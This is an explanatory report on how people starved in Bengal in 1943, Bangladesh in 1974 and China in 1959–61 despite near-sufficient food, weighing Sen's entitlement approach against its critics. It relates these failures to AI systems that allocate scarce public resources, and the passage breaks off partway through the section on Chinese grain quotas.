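# What famines and failed central plans imply for AI systems that allocate resources

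## What are entitlements, central plans and AI allocators?

A famine is mass starvation that sharply raises deaths across a population. Harvest failures help cause many famines, but a country's total food supply does not determine who eats. In a market economy, a person needs land, a wage or some other claim on food. In a planned economy, officials decide how much grain to take from each farm and where to send it. In either system, a group can lose access to food even when the country has enough, or nearly enough.

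Public bodies now leave some decisions about scarce goods to software. An AI allocator is an AI system that decides, formally or in practice, who gets how much of a scarce resource. A system decides in practice when, for example, a caseworker formally has the last word but approves nearly every recommendation it makes. This report covers how people came to starve in markets and planned economies that had enough food or nearly enough, and how strong the evidence is for each explanation. It also covers whether AI allocators that maximise a total could repeat those failures, and which guaranteed minimums, legal rights and sources of correction would prevent them.

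### Famine

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) used "starvation" to mean people going without adequate food and "famine" to mean a severe form of starvation that causes widespread death. He also distinguished famine, which is chiefly a sudden collapse in food consumption, from persistently low consumption and from a slow decline over decades. Famine can occur even while regular hunger is declining.

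Relief agencies need a sharper line than that. Most use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, a common scale that a partnership of governments, aid agencies and other organisations maintains. It has five phases of acute food insecurity, and the fifth is famine. For an area to count as in famine, three conditions must hold together:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
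- at least 30% of children suffer from acute malnutrition, by weight for height;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease acting together.

In a district of 100,000 people, the last condition means 20 deaths a day, or 1,800 over 90 days. Analysts leave out deaths from injury. If the overall death rate is below two a day per 10,000 people, they may instead use a rate of four a day per 10,000 children under five, provided the margin of error around the overall rate includes two. The area or group must have at least 10,000 people. A single household in the same condition is classified as being in "Catastrophe", and households can reach this state well before their district meets the famine threshold, because malnutrition and death lag behind the loss of food.

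The evidence is often incomplete. If analysts have clear proof of two conditions and good reason to expect the third, they can still classify a famine, at the same severity, on what FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* calls "reasonable" rather than "solid" evidence. Critics think even this standard is too demanding. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses* covers a letter in which Lumey and co-authors at Wageningen and Tufts universities warn that war zones usually lack reliable death counts, so a system that depends on such counts will tend to miss famines there. Demographic data for several twentieth-century famines, including the one in Ukraine, appeared only decades later.

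According to the *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026), acute food insecurity affected 266 million people in 2025, and parts of both Gaza and Sudan were in famine. This was the first time in the report's ten editions that two famines occurred in one year. Schoenthaler (2026), in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, reported in late November that two UN agencies expected hunger to worsen in 16 places over the following six months, with Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen in the most danger.

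The three conditions describe what has happened to people, whatever the cause, and none of them refers to the size of the harvest. Sudan's crisis has several causes. According to IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), an alert from October, drought has brought crop failures along with falling incomes and rising cereal prices, in a country already at war. The crop failures reduce the amount of food, while the lower incomes and higher prices reduce how much of the remaining food a family can buy. Sen's framework is meant to track this second effect.

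### Entitlement

Sen wrote that "starvation is the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat," and that a shortage of food is only one of its possible causes. To find the others, he asked how each person comes to have food. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) sets out the three parts of the answer most clearly.

A person's endowment is everything that he or she owns by law or settled custom, including land, tools, animals, skills, the capacity to work and membership of a community. The exchange entitlement mapping is the set of rates and rules by which an endowment turns into goods. For a farmer, the mapping includes the yield from land and labour. For a labourer, it is the wage relative to the price of food, and for an unemployed person in a welfare state, it is the rate of benefit. Applying the mapping to the endowment gives the entitlement, which is the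 set of all combinations of goods that the person can lawfully obtain. If no combination contains enough food, the person must starve unless he or she receives charity.

Sen listed four main routes by which people in a market economy come to own things:

- production: growing or making something with one's own resources, or with resources hired from willing owners;
- trade: exchanging what one owns with a willing partner;
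- own labour: owning one's capacity to work, and therefore the wage or the crop that it brings;
- transfer: receiving what its lawful owner gives or bequeaths.

The last route also includes state benefits. Charity is a borderline case because a gift belongs to the recipient once it arrives, but a hungry person cannot claim it beforehand. Osmani therefore excludes charity from the entitlement set but includes unemployment benefit. The set also excludes looted food.

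Any of these routes can fail. Osmani gives the example of a fisherman who lives on rice. He may lose his boat, which is a loss of endowment. He may keep the boat but catch too little, which is a failure of production. Or he may land his usual catch but find that the price of fish has fallen so far relative to rice that he can no longer buy a meal with it. A fourth kind of failure is the loss of a transfer, as would happen to a pensioner whose pension stops.

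Sen used "entitlement" to describe whatever the law and people's circumstances let them obtain, however unjust the result. The word misleads many readers because in ordinary speech it suggests something a person deserves. If a labourer starves because his wages buy too little, his entitlement was too small, but nobody violated it. As Sen said in *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, a 1985 lecture, "famine deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance". Gasper (1993), in *Entitlements Analysis*, traces much confusion to the label and usefully describes entitlement as purchasing power, broadened to include everything a person can acquire by means other than buying.

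Sen's book uses a related term, exchange entitlement, for everything a person can get by trade or production. Osmani shows that Sen's earlier work left production out. That narrower sense, what a person's labour or goods will buy at current wages and prices, is more useful.

Sen developed the entitlement framework in work on the Bengal famine of 1943. Investigators can use it to examine wages, prices, jobs and benefits for each group, whereas the older explanation, food availability decline, attributes famine to a fall in the total supply of food. The framework does not by itself explain any famine. Osmani points out that, by definition, a famine must come through a change in endowments or in the mapping, so no evidence could refute that claim.

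### A labourer and the price of rice

In Sen's formula, the most food that people with one thing to sell can get is the quantity they sell times its price, divided by the price of food. Suppose a labourer's household needs 30 kilograms of rice a month to avoid starvation. He works 25 days a month for 40 coins a day and spends all his wages on rice at 20 coins a kilogram, so the household gets 25 × 40 ÷ 20 = 50 kilograms. If the price of rice rises to 40 coins and his wage stays the same, the household gets 25 kilograms, 5 fewer than it needs.

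Suppose the district has 100 labouring households and 100 town households, all with the same income at first, and traders sell 10,000 kilograms of rice every month. If a building boom then triples what the town households earn and spend on rice, the price can double even though the supply hasn't fallen.

| | Each labouring household | Each town household | All 200 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before the boom | 1,000 coins | 1,000 coins | 200,000 coins |
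| Rice bought at 20 coins | 50 kg | 50 kg | 10,000 kg |
| Spending after the boom | 1,000 coins | 3,000 coins | 400,000 coins |
| Rice bought at 40 coins | 25 kg | 75 kg | 10,000 kg |

There is now twice as much money to spend on the same amount of rice, so the price doubles. The average supply is 50 kilograms a household in both months, far above the 30 that each needs, so an official who watched only the average would see nothing wrong, even though half the households now get less than 30. A sharecropper who took his 50 kilograms directly from the harvest would still have 50, which is why Sen thought a share of the crop was safer in a famine than a fixed money wage. A labourer who kept his wage rate but lost half his days of work could have bought only 25 kilograms even at the old price.

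### Central plans

A central plan replaces many of these exchanges with instructions. A state authority decides what producers must deliver and who receives it. For grain, planners set a target for the coming year, usually based on forecasts and reports of earlier harvests, and divide it into quotas for provinces, counties and farms. Officials then collect the grain through compulsory deliveries, known as procurement. The state distributes it to cities, the army, industry, export and reserves, and sometimes back to villages that have run short. Farmers keep what is left of the harvest, so a quota set too high, as many were in China in the late 1950s, leaves them short of grain.

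Sen observed that in a fully directed economy, each person may simply get an assigned bundle of goods, so their entitlement set contains only that bundle instead of a range of options. Most economies do this in some places, such as old people's homes, and Britain added rationing to its markets during the Second World War. Planning can also expand entitlements. Some socialist economies guaranteed work at a minimum wage, which protects a labourer from losing his job, though not from high food prices. But when a state bars private ownership of land and equipment, households lose most of their ability to obtain goods through their own production, and depend far more on the planners assigning them the right bundle.

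Planners also need some way to judge success, and they often choose an aggregate target, a single total or average to raise, such as tons procured. Tons procured is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, in this case whether the population eats. Proxies are unavoidable, and careful users allow for their weaknesses. When IPC analysts lack data on children's weight for height, they may use upper-arm circumference instead, but then the cut-off drops from 30% of children to 15%, other evidence must support the reading, and they can conclude at most "Famine Likely". According to Sen, reliance on food output per head has done real damage, because governments that saw it holding steady assumed all was well and responded late to growing hunger.

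### Allocation problems

Mathematicians and computer scientists describe such tasks in a general form. Suppose that an authority holds R tons of grain for n villages and sends amounts a₁, a₂, … aₙ. Its problem is to

maximise u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ), subject to a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ R, with no amount below zero.

The sum to maximise is the objective, which gives every possible allocation a score, with higher scores counting as better. Each term, such as u₁(a₁), is the benefit one village gets from its grain. The conditions after "subject to" are constraints, which any acceptable allocation must meet. Here they only stop the authority from sending grain it does not have and from taking grain away. A floor constraint would also require every village to receive at least a stated minimum. The authority cannot observe the benefits directly, so it estimates them from data about the recipients,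 such as population, harvests and prices.

Many public programmes face an allocation problem in which each person either gets a place or does not. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem by a population with known features x and outcomes y, a utility function u that scores the result of serving or not serving someone, and a capacity α, the share of people the programme can serve. A policy π turns a person's features into a probability of getting a place. The best policy maximises the average of u(y, π(x)) while keeping the average of π(x) at or below α.

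Suppose 10,000 job seekers apply for 1,000 places on a training course, so α is 0.1. If the objective awards one point for each place given to someone who would otherwise be out of work for a long time, the best policy is to estimate everyone's risk of long-term unemployment and give the places to the 1,000 people at highest risk. The other 9,000 get nothing. That may be tolerable for a training course, but it would not be for food, and the same formula applies to both.

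People choose the objective, the data and the capacity before any algorithm runs. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that these choices matter at least as much as the targeting rule, and that adding places can do far more good than perfecting the predictions. They test this on German records of job seekers and on household surveys for cash transfers in Ethiopia, where they vary the coverage of the data, the share of households eligible and the size of the payment. The most helpful change depends on the programme's starting point.

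### Kinds of AI allocator

The simplest AI allocator is a score that ranks applicants, like the one for the training course. Public services already use predictions to target people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite algorithms that direct tutoring to students at risk of dropping out, allocate public housing and identify vulnerable communities for early vaccination.

An optimiser works on the village problem instead. Its users specify the objective and the constraints, including the capacity of roads and warehouses, and the program calculates the shipments. Freight companies and aid agencies routinely use such programs. Many involve no machine learning, though the demand forecasts they use increasingly do.

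A learned policy, or treatment rule, turns data into decisions without ranking people by need. A risk score estimates who will fare worst, while a treatment rule estimates who will gain most from help. These can be different people. For example, the student most likely to drop out may be one who would drop out even with tutoring. Researchers have published many methods for learning treatment rules, but it is harder to establish how often public agencies use these rules to make decisions without human judgment than how often they use scores that way.

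Language-model agents are the newest kind of AI allocator. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, so it could read applications, check an inventory database and place orders. The use of agents to ration public goods is much less well documented than the use of scores. Agents would also be harder to inspect. An outsider can read an optimiser's objective and constraints in its program, but an agent's objective depends partly on written instructions and partly on what the model learned in training, which nobody can yet determine reliably.

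## Can people starve when there is enough food?

Sen's best-known case is the famine of 1943 in Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. The official Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* (1945) estimated about 1.5 million deaths. Sen applied the Commission's method and arrived at about three million. The famine struck the rural poor, while well-off people and industrial workers in and around Calcutta, the provincial capital, had enough food.

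Rice was Bengal's main food, and nearly three-quarters of it came from the winter crop, which farmers harvested in November and December and people ate over the following year. In March 1942 Japanese forces took Rangoon, which ended imports from Burma. In October a cyclone and three tidal waves struck the western coast, and a fungal disease then attacked the rice. Officials estimated that winter's crop at 83% of the average for the previous four years. A maund of rice (37 kilograms) cost about 7 rupees in Calcutta's wholesale market in December 1941, 13 to 14 rupees a year later, and 37 rupees in August 1943.

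The Commission concluded that the main cause was a serious shortage of rice. Sen rejected this, relying largely on the Commission's own figures.

### Sen's estimate of the supply

Sen calculated Bengal's rice supply for 1943 by adding the winter crop harvested at the end of 1942, the spring and autumn crops of 1943, and net imports. By official estimates, this supply was about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above that of 1941, when Bengal had no famine. He then made several corrections, choosing assumptions that favoured the shortage explanation.

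| What Sen counted | 1943 compared with 1941 |
|---|---|
| Rice, official estimates | 13% higher |
| Rice and wheat, after corrections to the official estimates | 11% higher |
| The same, per person | about 9% higher |
| The same, per person, without the extra grain imported in late 1943 | nearly 7% higher |

The last correction matters because hunger was at its worst in the third quarter of 1943, before much of that year's imported grain arrived.

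The Commission had run into the same difficulty with 1941 and explained it by supposing that Bengal entered 1943 with unusually small stocks from earlier harvests, though nobody had measured those stocks. As a rough check, Sen averaged the supply over two years at a time and found that the average for 1942 and 1943 was the highest in his series.

### Who could no longer buy rice

If supply was higher than in 1941, something other than a shortage must have kept people from getting food. Sen took the daily wages of unskilled men from the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum, a district in western Bengal, and compared them with local rice prices. The last column below converts his figures from seers, the local unit, to kilograms, at 0.93 kilograms to the seer.

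| Month | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of rice (rupees per seer) | Rice that a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.9 kg |
| February 1943 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.9 kg |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.6 kg |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.8 kg |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.9 kg |

By May 1943 a labourer earned about a third more money than in December 1941, but his wages bought a quarter as much rice. He had to feed his household on those wages, and he earned them only on the days when he found work. Rice had cost about the same in 1941 as in 1914, so employers and labourers had little practice in adjusting wages to prices. Labourers also earned much of their year's income at the winter harvest, at wages agreed before the price of rice tripled by early summer.

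People who sold services or higher-quality foods fared no better. In the Birbhum town of Bolpur, a barber could buy less than a fifth as much rice with the price of a haircut in May 1943 as in December 1941, and a fish seller could buy about a quarter as much with the price of a fish. As the countryside grew poorer, families cut back on fish, milk and crafts, and the people who sold them lost customers too.

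In the famine, people who grew rice were much safer than those who had to buy it. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues surveyed 386 villages afterwards. Sen calculated from their data that 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of peasant and sharecropper families. In five badly hit villages in Faridpur, an eastern district, the rates were 52% for farm labourers and 18% for peasants and sharecroppers.

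Sen called the Bengal famine a "boom famine". The government was paying for military construction partly by printing money, and soldiers, war workers and much of Calcutta could outbid villagers for rice. Farmers and traders then held rice back, expecting prices to rise further. This was a sound bet, as the price had doubled in a year while a loan in Calcutta cost about 7%. Provinces had also banned grain exports to one another, so cheaper rice from neighbouring provinces could not bring Bengal's price down.

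### The dispute over the harvest

A supply larger than that of 1941 could still have been too small. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, starts from what people needed. Bengal normally grew about 9 million tons of rice a year, roughly a pound a day for each adult man or the equivalent, which provided less than 2,000 kilocalories. In February 1943 a provincial minister estimated the year's rice at 6.9 million tons against a requirement of 9.3 million. A leading merchant put the shortfall at about one million tons. Ó Gráda, an economic historian, thinks the shortfall was real and that Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime, but that nobody can now establish how large it was.

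He also doubts that speculators were holding much rice. In August 1943, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in two days and found few hoards. An earlier search of the countryside had counted a little over 300,000 tons in the districts, and the provincial government itself said that almost none of it was surplus. Only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July concerned rice. If traders had held large stocks, their sales after the good harvest of late 1943 should have pushed the price well down, but in early 1944 rice cost about what it had two years before, after allowing for inflation. This is strong evidence against large merchant hoards. It is weaker evidence against Sen's claim that farmers held rice back, because a few extra sacks in each of many farmhouses are harder to find and easier to justify.

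The historian Tauger argues that the 1942 rice crop failed outright because brown spot, a fungal disease, was exceptionally virulent that year and the weather suited it across Bengal. In an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, he cited results from two research stations hundreds of miles apart, where none of the fifteen winter varieties resisted the disease and yields often fell to a tenth of the previous level. He also objects that Sen's harvest figures are forecasts. Officials multiplied the area under rice by an expected yield, so the figures could leave out losses from a disease that struck late.

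Sen replied to Tauger that two stations could not represent 27 districts, and that nobody had used the evidence on disease to calculate a total for the whole province. He said he had relied on the Commission's corrected figures, published in 1945, when it knew about the cyclone and the fungus. The Commission had judged the loss of the winter crop less serious than the loss before 1941, and a separate study by George Blyn found a higher yield per acre in 1942–43 than in 1940–41. Sen added that Tauger's account leaves out demand, even though the government was spending heavily and food prices had quadrupled. Tauger counters that hundreds of thousands of people fled Calcutta because they feared bombing, which would have reduced demand there.

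Sen's reply on the figures is only partly successful. According to Tauger, the Commission corrected the area under rice but kept the forecast yields, and yield is what a fungus reduces. Sen's estimate of the grain supply per person is also only 9% above the 1941 level. If the winter crop made up about 70% of the supply, overestimating that crop by roughly 12% would account for the whole difference. Errors of that size were quite possible. Nobody did a sample survey of Bengal's rice until after the famine, and when statisticians surveyed jute, another major crop, their estimates ranged from 2.6% above the official figure in 1941 to 52.6% above it in 1946. Tauger's evidence is also incomplete, because research plots can show that a disease was severe but not how much rice a province lost.

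The economist Peter Bowbrick has attacked Sen's figures since the 1980s. *Professor Sen's version*, a critique on his website, says the production data are too unreliable to support any argument. This weakens Sen's claim that there was no serious shortage, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of the harvest. The timing of the price rises fits neither side perfectly. Rice in Calcutta already cost about 40% more in September 1942, before the cyclone, than in December 1941, which supports Sen's emphasis on demand. But until October, the cost of living had risen slightly less in Calcutta than in Madras and Bombay, and Calcutta's increase overtook theirs only after the storm hit.

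Ó Gráda, one of Sen's critics, provides some of the best evidence for Sen's general approach. He compared death rates across 24 districts and found that the fall in farm output did little to explain them. Crop losses were proportionately greatest in the west, yet nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east. Eastern districts normally needed rice from elsewhere, and in the second half of 1943 black-market prices rose far higher there than in the west because trade between the two regions had broken down.

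Researchers still disagree about how much the harvest mattered. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food*, a chapter in a Cambridge book, describes later work as largely supporting Sen. Paul, a development economist, treats the harvest failure as a fact and asks whether better rural credit could have prevented the disaster. The evidence best supports a real shortfall of unknown size, which became a famine because of who could pay for food and whom the government chose to protect. Bengal therefore had nearly enough food, but it is a doubtful example of people starving amid plenty.

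### Allocation for the war

The provincial authorities had decided early to protect workers in Calcutta, which produced more than half of India's war-related output. In August 1942 they promised employers there to do all they could to keep essential food available at reasonable prices. By December, schemes run through the chambers of commerce covered 790,000 workers, and others covered 300,000 employees of the government, the railways, the port and the city. Officials called these workers and their dependants the "priority classes", and few of them can have been at risk of starvation.

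In late December 1942, officials seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around Calcutta to supply the city. They also tried three schemes for buying rice in the districts at controlled prices, but abandoned them in March 1943. Buyers for Calcutta then paid the market price, and rice prices in the districts rose sharply. These purchases kept factory workers fed but made rice more expensive for village labourers whom no scheme covered.

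The army feared a Japanese landing on the coast and wanted to leave nothing that invaders could use. From May 1942 officials removed about 40,000 tons of rice from three coastal districts. Most of it later went on sale elsewhere in Bengal, chiefly in Calcutta. The rice was under half a percent of a normal year's crop, but Sen thought that removing it added to local scarcity. Officials also took away or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. Fishermen and boatmen lost their living, and food became more expensive to bring in because the province moved its goods by river. Jungkow and Anderson (2024), in *Reassessing the Bengal Famine of 1943*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the geographic link between this policy and the famine.

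Only London could send large amounts of grain, because it controlled the ships. In December 1942 the Government of India asked for shipping space to import 600,000 tons of wheat. On 16 January London refused all but a small part. On 31 July the war cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, to be held at Colombo for instructions. General Auchinleck, who commanded the forces in India, wrote that importing food mattered at least as much as importing munitions. On 24 September the war cabinet decided that it could not divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. Ó Gráda considers this unwillingness to spare food and ships from the war effort the main cause of the famine, ahead of speculation.

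### The doctrine of sufficiency

Officials defended these refusals partly by arguing that India had enough grain in total. For months Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, maintained that the country had no overall shortage, only "maldistribution". The Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, and H. S. Suhrawardy, who became Bengal's food minister in the spring of 1943, took the same view. In May Suhrawardy said that officials must preach a "doctrine of sufficiency and sufficiency and sufficiency".

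In Ó Gráda's account, policy for much of 1943 rested on the belief that Bengal had enough rice, so if people were hungry, somebody must be hiding it. Officials hunted for hoarders and urged the public to stay calm. When the Governor of Bengal reported in July that searchers had found only 100,000 tons in large stocks, Linlithgow took it as proof of how much rice was available. That month Suhrawardy told representatives of the other provinces that Bengal was in the grip of a very great famine. They applauded a delegate who said that hoarding was the only reason people were starving. By mid-July Linlithgow had changed his mind and was pressing for imports, with Amery's support. The war cabinet answered with the two men's own earlier argument, holding that the shortage came from hoarding and that imports would not cure it.

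The belief that there was enough food did harm whether or not it was true. If Sen is right about the harvest, officials had a roughly accurate total and wrongly concluded from it that a famine was unlikely. In late 1942 the Government of India put the shortage of rice at 140,000 tons, and Amery told his colleagues in a memorandum that such deficits were serious but small compared with a national grain crop of 60 to 70 million tons. In January 1943 Linlithgow was still pressing Bengal's premier to send rice to Ceylon, "even if Bengal itself went short". By then a labourer's wage bought far less rice than it had a year before, but nobody was tracking that figure.

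If Ó Gráda and Tauger are right instead, the total was also wrong, and trust in it delayed imports that could have saved people. Bowbrick (2022) takes this point furthest in *Entitlement and food availability decline (FAD)*, arguing that the authorities of 1943 acted on the same belief that Sen later defended. This is unfair to Sen, who held that breaking any famine takes a large public stock of food, and who endorsed the criticism of London for refusing to send more. But Bowbrick makes a strong practical point that a government can manage the expense of importing grain it turns out not to need, while one that wrongly assumes plenty will discover its mistake too late, because grain takes months to arrive. He notes that rice took four months to get from Thailand to Sierra Leone in 1986, even with ships readily available.

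Announcing a shortage was also dangerous. After the minister published his low estimate in February 1943, the price of rice rose significantly, and one newspaper complained that he had encouraged hoarding. Suhrawardy later defended his own reassurances by saying that talk of shortage would have spread panic and pushed prices up. He had reason to worry, but reassurance without grain did not stop prices from rising. A high estimate of the total supply therefore delays relief, while a low one can drive the price beyond the reach of the poor before any grain has run out.

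### Bangladesh in 1974

Something similar happened a generation later in the eastern part of the same region, which had become independent Bangladesh. Floods in the summer of 1974 damaged crops and took away much of the work that farm labourers depended on. Rice prices soared, and famine followed in the autumn. Yet Sen found that the country had more food grain per person in 1974 than in any other year between 1971 and 1975. Hunger was worst before the main winter harvest, so people were dying while the flood-damaged crop was still in the fields.

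In theory, high prices should help during a famine by persuading traders to save grain for the leanest months and carry it to where it is scarcest. This works only if traders judge the coming harvest well and the hungry have money. In *The Performance of Rice Markets in Bangladesh During the 1974 Famine* (1985), the economist Martin Ravallion concluded that the market had overreacted to news of flood damage, so traders stored more rice than the eventual harvest justified. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped a labourer with no wages, because traders send rice where people will pay for it, and people without money cannot bid up the price.

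### What the entitlement approach leaves out

Sen's framework can be sound even if he was wrong about Bengal's rice. Osmani attributes part of the dispute to Sen's earlier, narrower definition, which critics kept attacking after he had broadened it. Osmani also notes that a fall in supply, however large, cannot explain why some groups starve and others do not. Daoud (2017), in *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity*, builds on this point to combine the rival explanations. In his model, the food available and the amount people need determine whether a whole society is short of food, and entitlements determine whose needs go unmet.

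Another objection is that Sen's definition covers only what people can obtain lawfully, so it fits badly where armed men take the food. He conceded this in 1981, but thought that most recent famines had occurred in societies with law and order. In Bengal, people died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was guarding. Stephen Devereux, in *Sen's Entitlement Approach* (2001), and Alex de Waal, who studied famine in Sudan, reply that the definition fits Bengal far better than the African famines of the 1980s and later, many of which were linked to war. Militias stole cattle, soldiers burned crops, and armies blocked relief. An analyst can record such a theft as a loss of endowment, but can't learn from prices and wages who ordered it or why. Devereux also objects that the approach treats people as separate owners of goods, when families and communities often decide together who eats.

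Disease is another weak point, because many people in a famine die of infection. In Bengal, starvation was at its worst in the late summer and autumn of 1943, but deaths peaked in December, as farmers brought in an excellent crop, and stayed high through most of 1944. The Famine Inquiry Commission found that malaria killed more people than any other epidemic disease. Hunger had weakened the victims, and the search for food had driven them into crowded towns, where they caught and spread infections. In *Famine that Kills* (1989), de Waal similarly attributed most of the deaths in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 1984–85 to disease, which spread through dirty water and crowded settlements. He also found that many families had chosen to go hungry to keep their animals and seed for the following year. A relief agency that restored everyone's purchasing power but neglected water and vaccination would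 still have lost many of these people.

The framework works better for what a state takes by law. Officials in Bengal acted under legal orders when they removed the fishermen's boats, and the fishermen's entitlements still shrank. A compulsory grain quota reduces farmers' entitlements in the same way, because they are no longer entitled to eat grain that the state has a legal claim to.

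## Why did China's grain quotas cause famine in productive regions?

By 1959 Chinese peasants had almost no lawful way to get food except from their collective farm. Collectivisation began in 1952 with households pooling land and tools, and ended in 1958 with compulsory communes of about 5,000 households each. The state banned grain markets and private grain storage, communal kitchens served the meals, and officials stopped hungry people from leaving. In Sen's terms, a peasant's entitlement was a share of whatever grain the commune had left after state procurement.

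Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61, most of them in the countryside. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The state needed grain to feed a growing urban workforce and to pay for foreign machinery. The harvest fell by about 15% in 1959, yet officials collected more grain than the year before. Deaths peaked early in 1960. Epidemics played a much smaller part than in Bengal, partly because few people could travel.

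Most researchers agree that a poor harvest followed by heavy procurement led to the famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue that these could not have caused it on their own, because the countryside as a whole still had enough grain to keep everyone alive. Some villages must have had far less than others. Meng, Qian and Yared trace much of that inequality to how planners set the quotas.

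### What the villages had left

Their food accounts cover 19 provinces, which held 77% of the population and suffered about 87% of the famine deaths. From each harvest, they subtracted the grain the state took and did not sell back, divided the rest by the rural population, and converted the result to calories at 3,587 per kilogram.

| Harvest | Grain produced (million tons) | Share taken by the state | Grain left per rural person | Calories per person per day |
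|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 285 kg | 2,802 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 289 kg | 2,842 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 237 kg | 2,329 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 221 kg | 2,168 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | 212 kg | 2,080 |

They compared these figures with two benchmarks, both averaged over the ages and sexes in the 1953 census. An average person needed 1,871 calories a day for heavy farm work and healthy child growth, and 804 to stay alive. After the 1959 harvest, the villages had nearly three times what survival required. The average was even lower after the 1961 harvest, when the death rate was back to normal. By then peasants could grow some food for themselves, food the table leaves out, and the state had sent grain to the countryside.

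The survival benchmark is very low. It starts from 900 calories a day for a grown man, which two economists had used as the minimum for a man to do some work, and scales this down for everyone else. Meng and colleagues support this figure with the Minnesota starvation experiment, in which they put the lowest intake at about 900 calories. But an earlier version of their study, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010), gave the volunteers' diet as about 1,560 calories a day for six months. If a man needs 1,560 calories and other people's needs rise in proportion, the benchmark becomes about 1,390.

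The estimate of the food supply may also be too high. The demographer Basil Ashton and his colleagues put it at 1,820 calories per person a day in 1959, just below the benchmark for heavy work. They divided the grain left after procurement among the whole population, although city people mostly ate the procured grain, so their figure probably understates what villagers had. But the higher figure of 2,329 makes no allowance for seed, animal feed or spoilage. If these used up a fifth of the grain, villagers would have had about 1,860 calories.

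All these averages are above even the stricter survival benchmark. The average would have fallen below 804 calories only if the state had taken 73% of the 1959 harvest, three times the recorded share, and below 1,390 only if it had taken more than half. Unequal shares must therefore have mattered, but saying that average food was "three times" what people needed overstates the margin. If the average was 2,329 calories and the survival level was 804, a village would have reached the limit only with 65% less food than average. If they were 1,820 and 1,390, about a quarter less would have been enough, and differences of that size between villages are easy to imagine.

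An annual average also hides changes in how much people ate during the year. Survivors remembered communal kitchens that served large meals in the autumn and then suddenly ran out of food. If a village averaged 2,329 calories per person a day over the year but ate 3,500 a day for six months, it would have had fewer than 1,200 a day for the other six.

### Where people died

The death toll varied greatly from place to place. According to official statistics cited in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019), the national death rate rose from 12 per 1,000 people in 1958 to 25 in 1960. In Jiangsu, a province on the east coast, it rose from 9 to 18, and in neighbouring Anhui it rose from 12 to 69.

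Meng and colleagues found that provinces that grew more grain per head had more deaths during the famine. They compared each province's deaths with its grain production the year before, allowing for its total and urban population and for changes that affected the whole country. During the famine, a province with 1% more grain per head had about 0.14% more deaths, but in ordinary years there was no such link. The link was strong for deaths in 1959 and 1960 and had disappeared by 1961, after the government had begun to respond.

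This comparison is between provinces. In their earlier paper, Meng and colleagues followed the same provinces over time and found that deaths rose after worse harvests, so good harvests were not themselves dangerous. People were at risk because they lived on land from which the state expected a lot of grain.

Officials at the time exaggerated harvests. If they exaggerated most where most people were dying, the link between high production and deaths could be false. Meng and colleagues therefore made their own estimates of the harvests. They fitted a formula to data from 1949–57 and 1962–82, relating each province's grain production to its temperature, rainfall, suitability for grain, rural population and land area. The formula accounted for 93% of the variation in production in those years. They then entered the weather and population of the famine years to predict what each province had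 grown. The link with deaths was slightly stronger with these predictions than with the official figures.

They also measured the famine's severity without using official death records. The 1990 census shows how many people born in each year were still alive, and a severe famine reduces that number for the famine years because more infants die and fewer babies are born. In 511 counties, the researchers compared the number of survivors in farming households with spring temperature, spring rainfall and the suitability of the land. Counties with better growing conditions had relatively fewer survivors from the famine years, even compared only with others in the same province.

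The predicted harvests come from a formula fitted to years without the Great Leap Forward, so they are too high wherever the campaign took workers or land away from farming. If naturally productive provinces had the most zealous leaders, they could have suffered most because of the campaign instead of the quotas. Meng and colleagues tested this for 17 provinces with several measures of zeal, including the growth of steel production, attendance at communal kitchens and the number of officials purged in 1957. The productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous, which is evidence against this explanation, though the sample is small.

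Kasahara and Li criticise the study on two other grounds. Its main test of the quota system covers only 19 provinces and does not account for lasting differences between them. Its count of survivors also mixes deaths with births that never happened, and it misses adults and old people who died. They instead collected death rates and grain records for individual counties and compared each county with itself over time. They too found that during the Great Leap Forward, quotas responded less to the current harvest and took a larger share from productive counties. This is the best independent support for Meng and colleagues' explanation.

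### How fixed quotas leave productive regions short

Planners in the 1950s aimed to collect everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed, which meant taking a larger share from productive regions than from poor ones. They set each region's quota at the start of the year, using the latest harvest they had verified. Verification often took more than twelve months, so the harvest figure was usually at least two years old. Officials collected the full quota in October and November, even if the crop had failed.

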